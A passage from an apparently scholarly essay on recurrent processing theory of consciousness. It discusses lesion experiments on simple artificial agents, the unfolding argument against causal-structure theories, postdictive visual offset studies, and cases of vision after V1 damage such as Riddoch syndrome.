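| On | Off | 0.9 | 7 steps |
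| Off | Off | 0 | Gone at the next step |

Sanyal disabled feedback and integration together at step 3 and compared the result with a sham lesion that changed nothing. Sanyal measured persistence as the area under the curve of N over 150 steps.

| Variant | Loss of area | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 0 | About 0% |
| Loop | 19.12 | 20.3% |
| Loop and emotion | 27.62 | 27.9% |

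The lesion takes the agent from the first row of the α table to the last, removing both feedback and integration, so its effect cannot be attributed to feedback alone. Part of the fall comes from losing a running average, which prolongs a signal even without feedback. We can't separate the two contributions by subtraction either, because each mechanism prolongs the other's effect. In the example, switching off feedback alone shortens the half-life by about 31 steps and switching off integration alone shortens it by about 28, although it can fall by only 34 in total. Sanyal's code has separate switches for the two mechanisms, so somebody could easily run the missing conditions.

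N has no memory of its own and receives information about the past only through feedback. The equations therefore suggest that, with feedback off and integration on, N would return to its resting level at once, while X would keep fading by a fifth at each step. A researcher recording only N would conclude that persistence had vanished, while one recording only X would conclude that some had survived. Two laboratories could easily disagree in the same way if they recorded different layers of cortex, where the equations are unknown.

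The percentages are also hard to interpret. They imply that N averaged about 0.63 in the intact loop variant and 0.50 after the lesion. Since the software adds a constant 0.5 at every step, the lesion seems to have removed nearly everything the loop contributed. But the loop recirculates the constant as well as the stimulus, which would keep N above 0.5 even if the agent sensed nothing. In a separate test, the agent touched a hazard for one step, and the software then removed the hazard. The area above baseline afterwards was only about 0.24 for the loop variant and 0.15 for the variant with emotion. Much of what the lesion removed may therefore have been a raised resting level rather than a lingering response to a stimulus.

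Sanyal accepts that the result is partly circular, because the loop was built to produce persistence, and treats the lesion mainly as a check that the software works as designed. The hazard test is more informative. Both loop variants had a signal that outlasted the hazard, but the variant with emotion kept planning cautious turns for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the other. The persistent signal affected caution only when another part of the agent used it.

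Sanyal describes the system as "not a neural RPT model" and does not claim that any of the agents is conscious. The system's loop carries a single number. That may be enough for a minimal version of RPT-1, mainly because RPT-1 demands so little, but it falls far short of the organised scene that RPT-2 requires.

### Phua's lesions and the complexity score

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained agents to remember cues while moving around a small grid. The agents learned by imitating correct actions supplied by a program. For the main comparisons, Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random seeds.

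| Agent | Design | Complexity score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Feedforward, with no memory | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| A1 | Recurrent, with 64 memory units | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| B1 | Recurrent, with a workspace of four memory slots | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| B2 | As B1, with a self-model that monitors the workspace | Not in this comparison |

In the first experiment, Phua replaced the output of B2's self-model with zeros. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the probability that the agent was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight. In the second experiment, Phua shrank B1's workspace. With four slots, the agent reported both of two cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes. With two slots, it did so in 28.1%, and with none, it never did.

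The wiring made the most dramatic of these results inevitable. B2's confidence output took its information only from the self-model, so without the self-model it gave nearly the same answer every time. In the second experiment, the cues reached the agent only through the workspace, so removing the workspace blocked them. A0 and A1 performed near chance on the same task because they never received the cues.

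Results that the wiring did not guarantee are more informative. When Phua added noise to the workspace, B1's accuracy dropped to 75% at a noise level of only about 4% of the signal's size, while B2 stayed above 80% even at 50%. B2 was still robust when Phua let its actions bypass the self-model, so its advantage must come at least partly from something else in its design or training. Without that control, it would have been hard to tell which component was responsible, as it is with Sanyal's joint lesion.

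The complexity score imitates PCI but uses a pulse of noise instead of a magnetic pulse. B1 scored far lower than A0 and A1, even though much of its behaviour depends on a shared store, so tighter integration does not always produce a more complex response. Phua's explanation is that a shared bottleneck makes activity more redundant and draws it back towards a few familiar patterns, so it compresses well, whereas the disorderly activity of a failing agent compresses badly. The comparison was between agents with different designs, and Phua did not measure a fall in the score after a lesion.

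Phua set out to test workspace theory, higher-order theories and a measure inspired by IIT. The study did not test RPT, and Phua states that the agents are not conscious. The comparison most relevant to RPT is between A0, which has no memory, and A1, which has recurrence. A1 did not score higher than A0, which had the highest average of all the agents but also the most variable scores. A1 differs from A0 in more than its feedback, so this result is weak evidence about recurrence. It is better evidence against using a PCI-style score to detect recurrence in software.

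The synthetic blindsight result is also a problem for anyone looking for the same pattern in people or mice. RPT predicts roughly this pattern, preserved accuracy with uninformative confidence, when feedback fails. But Phua's agent showed it even though, by Phua's account, the agent had no experience to lose. The pattern can therefore count as evidence of lost experience only in a subject that we already have good reason to think is conscious.

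Artificial networks are probably most useful to RPT for testing the measures that neuroscientists use on brains, such as the delay of the figure signal, the persistence of decoding and a complexity score. Researchers could train a vision network with both feedback and lateral connections to find texture figures, delete one kind or the other, and apply these measures. Nobody knows for certain which connections produced a late signal in a brain, but the researchers would know which ones they had deleted from the network, so they could check which measures correctly identified the missing connections. A measure that couldn't distinguish missing feedback from missing lateral connections under these ideal conditions would be hard to trust in an EEG recording.

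### The unfolding argument

Even a perfect ablation faces a more general objection, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, describe its target as any theory on which consciousness depends on a particular causal structure regardless of what the system outwardly does. IIT is the main example. Doerig and colleagues include RPT as well, because they take it to require implementational recurrence. The argument can be set out in five steps:

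1. Researchers find out what a system experiences from its outward behaviour, including what it reports.
2. For any recurrent network, it is possible to build a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a finite time.
3. The two networks would therefore make the same reports, place the same bets and pass or fail the same tests.
4. Researchers cannot appeal to the internal difference between the networks, because whether that difference matters for consciousness is the very thing they want to discover.
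5. So no behavioural experiment can show that recurrence matters. If the theorist trusts the feedforward network's reports of experience, the theory is false. If the theorist dismisses them because the network is feedforward, nothing the network does could ever count against the theory.

The two-area model used earlier shows how the second step works. In that model, the lower area keeps 0.7 of its activity at each step and receives 0.25 of the higher area's activity as feedback. Unfolding the model gives each step its own copy of both areas. The feedback connection becomes a forward connection, from the higher area in one layer to the lower area in the next. After one step the two areas are at 0.70 and 0.25, so the lower area in the second layer receives 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.55, as in the original. Every later value matches too, though no unit affects itself. The unfolded network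 is much larger, with 42 units instead of 2 for twenty steps. If we treat each of a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons as one unit and copy it for every millisecond, a single second takes 86 trillion units.

Proponents of IIT accept this step. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that a feedforward network can approximate the behaviour of a network with feedback for computations of limited length, though it usually needs many more units. They conclude that the feedforward network would be unconscious however well it imitated us.

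### Replies to the argument

Tononi and Koch's position offers a reply to the first step. They regard behaviour as a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but not in machines. On this view, researchers should test a theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to cases where reports are uninformative. This is a common approach in science. But in people, recurrence and the functions it performs always occur together. Tests on people could therefore support both the theory that recurrence produces experience and the theory that those functions do, but these theories imply opposite conclusions about whether the unfolded network is conscious.

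Another reply rejects the fourth step. Johannes Kleiner defends the relevance of internal states in *Brain states matter* (2020), and Lamme's method of settling disputed cases by comparing them with clear ones also depends on internal states. But every clear case involves a brain with feedback, so we cannot use these cases to judge a system that does the same things without feedback. Lamme would need another reason to pick recurrence, such as its link with learning, and a critic could reply that learning is a function too.

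One can also question how equivalent the two networks are. The unfolded copy works only for as many steps as it has layers, although its builder can always add more layers. It also responds differently to damage. Cutting the feedback connection in the two-area model lowers the lower area's activity at step 5 from 0.40 to 0.17. Cutting one of the corresponding connections in the unfolded version, between the first and second layers, lowers it only to 0.37, because the later layers have connections of their own. An experimenter could therefore tell the networks apart by cutting connections, but this would only confirm the undisputed difference in their wiring and would not show which of them has experiences.

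RPT can answer this argument in a way that IIT cannot. *From cacophony to hierarchy* classes RPT as a theory about computation. If Lamme accepts the algorithmic reading, the unfolded network counts as recurrent, because its layers repeat the same operations with the same weights. RPT would then imply that both networks are conscious or that neither is. This answers the argument only partly, because a gigantic table listing the right response to every possible sequence of inputs would also behave in the same way over a finite time, without repeating any operations. RPT would have to deny that the table was conscious, so the same argument would apply to the table and the networks.

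At that point the problem is no longer specific to recurrence, and *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) states it in general form. Whenever researchers test a theory's predictions against behaviour, they can in principle change the system's internal workings without changing its behaviour, so that the prediction no longer matches the behaviour. If the theory ties experience so closely to behaviour that no mismatch could arise, no test could falsify it. Workspace and higher-order theories also describe internal organisation, so if their supporters use the unfolding argument against RPT, they face a version of it themselves.

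### Which experiments the argument reaches

The argument applies most directly to comparisons between different systems. Suppose a recurrent chatbot and a feedforward one give the same answers. No conversation, confidence rating or wager could show that only the recurrent one was conscious. The same limit applies to behavioural tests of agents like Phua's and Sanyal's, and both researchers more or less accept this when they decline to draw conclusions about experience.

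The unfolding argument does not apply in the same way to the silencing experiments. A mouse behaves differently when its feedback is silenced, unlike an unfolded network, which behaves the same as the original. The change shows that feedback does something in the mouse's brain. If a person went on seeing normally without the relevant feedback, RPT would fail as a theory of how people see, even though unfolded networks exist.

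Silencing feedback cannot show whether something else could replace it. If surgeons replaced a patient's visual cortex with an unfolded, feedforward device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the patient would describe the room exactly as before. The patient would have lost all visual experience on the implementational reading of RPT, but might have lost none on the algorithmic reading. Lamme has allowed both readings, and we could not determine which is right from the patient's reports.

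## Recurrence without experience, and experience without V1

Critics of RPT cite real people as well as the imaginary unfolded visual cortex. Some apparently fail to experience a stimulus even though recurrent processing should have occurred, while others report seeing things after losing much of V1. How strongly each case counts against RPT depends on whether the recurrence that the theory specifies was present and on how the researchers established what the person experienced.

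### Offsets that cancel out

In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig base their challenge on postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. If a green disc replaces a red one after 20 ms, people see a single yellow disc. RPT can explain this, because the colours could merge before recurrent processing makes anything conscious. Michel and Doerig put local recurrence at 100 to 150 ms after a stimulus, so they look for merging over much longer intervals.

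Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, report integration intervals of up to 450 ms. Their display starts with a central vertical line made of an upper and a lower segment. A new pair of lines then appears every 40 ms, one line on each side and further out than the last, so people see two streams of lines moving apart. If the experimenters shift the lower segment of the central line slightly to the left or right, people see this offset in the moving stream, even though the later lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel.

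Ten people watched one of the streams and reported the direction of the offset. The researchers had adjusted the offsets so that each person reported a single one correctly on about 75% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They then added an opposite offset 290, 450 or 570 ms after the first. Even after the researchers explained the display and asked only about the first offset, nobody could report it when the opposite one came 290 ms later. When it came 450 ms later, about half could. At 570 ms, the offsets no longer cancelled each other.

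A second experiment, with nine people, suggests that this does not depend only on how close together the offsets are. An opposite offset at 330 ms cancelled the first, but people could report a third one at 490 ms, only 160 ms after the second. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues propose that the brain gathers features unconsciously during a window of up to 450 ms and that people perceive the combined result when the window ends.

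Michel and Doerig also cite an experiment by Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) that used magnetic pulses. Five people viewed two lines with opposite offsets, one after the other in the same place for 30 ms each, and saw a single line with a small offset. The researchers had balanced the offsets so that responses split evenly between them without a pulse. According to Kozuch, pulses over visual cortex 45 to 95 ms after the first offset appeared made the second one dominate, and later pulses, up to 370 ms, made the first one dominate. A pulse that only blurred a finished percept should have left responses evenly split, so some information about the separate offsets had probably survived.

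### Did recurrent processing occur?

Michel and Doerig infer recurrence rather than measure it. People can see the first offset when nothing cancels it, so it must be able to trigger local recurrence. An opposite offset at 450 ms cannot prevent recurrence that happened 300 ms earlier. Recurrence must therefore have occurred on the cancelled trials too, although people could not report the first offset. By the same standard, they set aside the retro-cueing experiments described earlier, because the faint stimulus might not have triggered recurrence until the cue arrived.

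RPT has a partial defence, because the later lines in the moving display mask the central one. *Information Integration and Information Storage in Retinotopic and Non-Retinotopic Sensory Memory* describes a test of this masking in which people saw the display twice, once without the central line, and were asked which presentation contained it. *Invisibility and interpretation* reports that observers cannot tell whether the central line has an offset and see the offset only on the lines that follow. If masking interrupts recurrence, as RPT holds, the central line may never have received the recurrent processing that the theory requires.

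This defence probably doesn't solve the problem. When nothing cancels the offset, people see it on the later lines, including those that appear within the first 130 ms. Recurrent processing of those lines should finish by about 280 ms, well before an opposite offset at 450 ms. A defender would have to add that the visual system waits until the end of the window to assign the offset to any line.

The evidence about experience is also less clear than Michel and Doerig suggest. They describe a single offset as easily seen and its loss as all-or-none. But if people who score 75% either see the offset or guess, they see it on only half of the trials, so their failure to separate two faint, opposite offsets is not so surprising. A stronger test would use offsets large enough that people report them almost perfectly when each is shown alone.

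### The cost of an unreportable experience

A defender could also accept that recurrence occurred and say that people experienced the first offset, but that the combined percept replaced it before they could report it. Michel and Doerig argue that this reply would undermine most of the evidence for RPT. Lamme treats masked stimuli as unseen because observers are attending to the right place and ready to respond, so a lapse of attention or memory cannot explain why they fail to report the stimulus. The people watching for offsets were also attending and ready to respond, so by the same reasoning they did not experience the first offset.

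If they had an experience that they could not report, people who miss a masked target might have one too. This would fit the theory of Semir Zeki, a neuroscientist at University College London, who proposes that people experience a feature as soon as a visual area processes it. Masking would then give no reason to prefer Lamme's theory to Zeki's. Recordings in which a mask removes late V1 activity do not help, because they link that activity to experience only if we believe people who say they saw nothing.

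This seems right, and it makes appealing to an unreportable experience a poor defence. The result does not favour workspace theory either. Michel and Doerig acknowledge that a 400 ms window is hard to reconcile with a global broadcast at about 300 ms.

### Adding stability to the theory

Kozuch accepts people's reports and revises the theory, proposing that information in recurrent loops becomes conscious only if the loops represent it stably and "actionably". Information is actionable if other parts of the brain can use it as a sign that something is present, and stable if it stays usable despite a disturbance, such as another stimulus or a magnetic pulse. Kozuch argues that the conflicting stimuli leave the visual system with competing interpretations, so the information about each offset is too disorganised to count as a representation. Scharnowski and colleagues preferred a similar explanation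 for their own results.

The main evidence for this disorganisation is that a later offset or pulse can change what people report, which is also the result the revision has to explain. A later study of the moving display, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence*, attributes the length of the window to processing load. This is consistent with the visual system still settling on an interpretation during the window, but does not show that the first offset was unstable during that time.

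Kozuch suggests independent signs of stability, including synchronised activity, stronger coupling between areas and convergence on an attractor. If researchers found the right sign while people remained unaware of the offset, that would count against the revised theory. So the revision can be tested, although Kozuch reports no such test.

The revised theory implies a more specific prediction than Kozuch states. Trials with and without the opposite offset are identical until it appears, so the brain's processing before then cannot depend on which kind of trial it is. If the first offset is still too unstable to be conscious at 400 ms on a trial where it is later cancelled, it must also be too unstable at 400 ms when no opposite offset follows. The revised theory therefore implies that some people who see a single offset do not see it until more than 400 ms after it appears. If signs of stability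 appeared at 200 ms on single-offset trials, defenders would have to give up the revision or return to positing unreportable experiences.

Response times would be a simpler test of actionability. If someone correctly reported a single offset within 400 ms, they would have used the information before the window closed, while an opposite offset could still cancel it. The information would therefore have been actionable already, and only its lack of stability could explain why it was not yet conscious.

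Even if the revision passes these tests, it weakens the case for a local theory. If experience begins only after 300 or 400 ms, frontal areas have had plenty of time to contribute to it.

### Recurrence elsewhere in the brain

Lamme accepts that some kinds of recurrence are not sufficient for experience, because recurrent circuits are so common outside the visual system. Michel and Doerig point out that the theory's background conditions can include intact connections between thalamus and cortex, so a piece of visual cortex kept alive in a bottle would not refute it.

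It is also hard to establish that the other circuits produce no experience. People report no experiences from loops in their spinal cords, but anyone who accepts unreportable experiences cannot treat this as proof that there are none. Most people will take this as a reason to restrict the theory rather than to believe in spinal experiences.

If consciousness were defined as recurrence, doctors could declare a patient conscious from a brain recording alone. Jacobs and Sack compare two studies of vegetative patients. In one, researchers assumed that the patients were unconscious and found that feedforward processing was intact but feedback was impaired. In the other, researchers asked patients to imagine certain actions, found activity like that of healthy people, and concluded that the patients might be aware. The first study used a judgement about consciousness to interpret brain activity,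 while the second used brain activity to make a judgement about consciousness. Adopting Lamme's definition would mean taking the second approach without showing that it is correct.

Brain scans pose a more specific challenge to RPT, because visual areas can respond to a stimulus that people do not see. Kozuch replies that these responses are much weaker. In one study, masked words produced only 19% as much activity as visible words in visual areas beyond V1, and 9% as much in the fusiform cortex, a higher visual area. A grating that people could not see because of binocular rivalry produced about 10% as much activity as a visible one. Kozuch infers that recurrent loops did not form. That inference is too strong, because fMRI cannot separate recurrent from feedforward activity, and a weak response may contain some of both. For the same reason, the scans cannot refute RPT.

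### Seeing motion with a damaged V1

In 1917, the neurologist George Riddoch reported that some patients blinded by damage to V1 could still consciously see movement. Unlike people with blindsight, patients with what is now called Riddoch syndrome say they see something. *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon* notes that the vision left after such damage varies considerably between patients.

Beyh, Rasche and colleagues (2023), in *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome*, studied ST, a man in his early fifties. A stroke had damaged his left V1 and blinded him in much of his right visual field. He could not detect still dots there but saw the same dots when they moved quickly. He described the shapes and colours he saw as a "flickering smudge".

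In the scanner, a checkerboard drifted up or down in the blind region for 2.5 seconds. ST reported its direction and rated his certainty from 1 to 3. He was right on all 20 trials with a coarse, fast, high-contrast pattern, and his accuracy across all coarse patterns was 84%. He performed at chance with fine patterns, yet his certainty averaged 2.65 for fast, high-contrast ones. He was also at least somewhat certain on about half the trials with no pattern.

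ST probably had some visual experience, because he described it and distinguished moving dots from still ones. His certainty ratings are weaker evidence, because they concerned the direction of motion, not whether he saw anything, and they were often high when there was nothing to see. Beyh and colleagues interpret those high ratings as signs of hallucination, perhaps caused by his expectation of motion, but the same expectation might instead have made him overconfident.

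The lesion mainly affected V1 but may also have damaged V2. Some V1 tissue near the back of the brain survived, but it serves central vision, and the researchers kept the checkerboard out of the parts of the visual field that ST could still see. V5, the motion area, was intact and still had a direct connection from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to V1.

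Other research helps explain why perception of fast motion might survive such damage. *A clinico-anatomical dissection of the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways* reports that signals from very fast motion can reach human V5 up to 40 ms before they reach V1. *Area V5* reports that most V5 neurons in monkeys still respond to visual stimuli, though less vigorously, after researchers disconnect the area from V1.

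In ST's V5, consistent patterns of activity appeared when he was certain, even with nothing on the screen, but not when he was uncertain and performing at chance. In V2 and V3, consistent patterns appeared whenever there was a stimulus, whether or not he was aware of it. He may have seen motion when V5 exchanged signals with another area, but the results fit the theory of Zeki, who co-wrote the study, at least as well. Zeki's theory requires only that V5 process the motion. The scanner took one image every 3.4 seconds, which is far too slow to show whether any exchange occurred.

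### Spared tissue and other loops

Kozuch reviews several more cases, which differ in how much of V1 remained and in what might have replaced it.

| Case | Reported or apparent vision | Possible substitute for the damaged V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations after V1 damage (Charles Bonnet syndrome) | Vivid images of things that are not there | Surviving V1 tissue, since the damage was incomplete |
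| A 61-year-old trained with flickering light | Simple form and brightness in the blind field | The undamaged hemisphere, which responded to stimuli on both sides |
| A child with severe damage to V1 in both hemispheres since birth | Only somewhat impaired vision at about five | Strengthened connections between the LGN and higher visual areas |
| GY, the blindsight patient mentioned earlier | A moving phosphene in the blind field when pulses stimulated V5 in both hemispheres | Connections between the two V5 areas |
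| People viewing a figure that extended into the blind field | An afterimage of the missing half | Cooperation between the hemispheres |

The first two cases are weak evidence against a role for V1, because other V1 tissue was available. Kozuch also treats the child's vision as compatible with the original theory, because another area may have taken over. But if another area can take over from V1, V1 is not necessary. Rewiring in early life is therefore compatible with the claim that vision needs recurrence, but not with the claim that it needs V1.

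Kozuch accepts the last two cases, along with Riddoch syndrome, as probable examples of experience without a working V1. In GY, pulses to V5 produced a phosphene in the blind field only when they stimulated both sides, with the damaged side first. This order suggests that activity from the damaged side produced a phosphene only in combination with activity from the other side.

However, GY and ST each had an intact V1 in the other hemisphere. Signals could have travelled from V5 on the damaged side to the opposite V5, from there to the healthy V1, and back again. These cases count against requiring a loop to include the part of V1 that represents the stimulus, but not against requiring it to include some part of V1. An adult who saw motion after losing all of V1 on both sides would be a much better counterexample. Beyh and colleagues cite a patient with Riddoch syndrome after damage to both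 hemispheres, but this patient would qualify only if no working V1 remained.

### Does the revised theory predict anything new?

Kozuch concludes that V1 is usually needed to form the relevant loops, but that other connections can sometimes do the job. The revised theory has three claims:

- Simple visual content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it stably, actionably and "in the right way".
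- Loops between early and mid-level visual areas are sufficient for such experiences.
- These experiences normally occur in those loops, except when something else helps other loops to form.

Taken literally, the second claim omits stability, so the cancelled offsets could count against it again. Kozuch presumably means the same conditions to apply.

Dropping the location requirement also makes it harder to say which loops count. A loop in the spinal cord is still excluded because it does not represent hue or brightness. But Kozuch allows that loops involving prefrontal cortex might produce other kinds of conscious states, and admits that the theory could then predict more experience than people seem to have. The proposed solution is that only the right kind of recurrence counts, which accommodates the objection but makes no predictions.

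The revision about V1 makes new predictions. In Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment, a pulse over V5 caused a moving phosphene and a pulse over V1 removed it. Kozuch predicts that a third pulse, over V5 in the other hemisphere, might restore the phosphene by giving the first V5 another area to form a loop with. The original theory gives no reason to expect this. The third pulse could also produce its own phosphene on the opposite side of the visual field, so people would have to report where they saw motion. As a control, experimenters could use the same three pulses but stimulate the opposite V5 first, since that order did not work in GY.

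Kozuch also predicts that visual areas with fewer connections should depend more on V1. Experiments could disprove this too, provided researchers chose a measure of connectivity beforehand. Kozuch's remaining prediction about V1 is that suppressing it in one hemisphere should be less likely to hide a coherent figure in the centre of the visual field than a stimulus entirely on the affected side. This prediction is less informative because other theories could make it too, since the healthy hemisphere would still receive half of the central figure.

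If the third pulse failed to restore the phosphene, a defender could say the pulse was too weak, unless both sides had agreed on its strength beforehand. If it succeeded, the result would show that V1 can be replaced, but not that its replacement has to form a recurrent loop, because the extra pulse might only add to the activity in the first V5.

To test that, researchers would have to interrupt the replacement loops. They could study monkeys that still responded to fast motion after losing V1 in both hemispheres, and use light to silence the terminals through which V5 signals to V2, the thalamus and the opposite V5. Recordings would have to confirm that V5's initial response stayed normal. The monkeys could do a version of the task suggested earlier for mice, choosing a direction of motion or "nothing", except on some trials where they had to choose a direction. If the revised theory is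 right, silencing should make them report "nothing" more often, but they should still choose the correct direction above chance when forced to choose. On Zeki's theory, they should continue to see the motion.

If lateral connections within V5 also count as recurrent loops, the revised theory would be very hard to distinguish from Zeki's, because an active V5 probably always has some lateral signalling.
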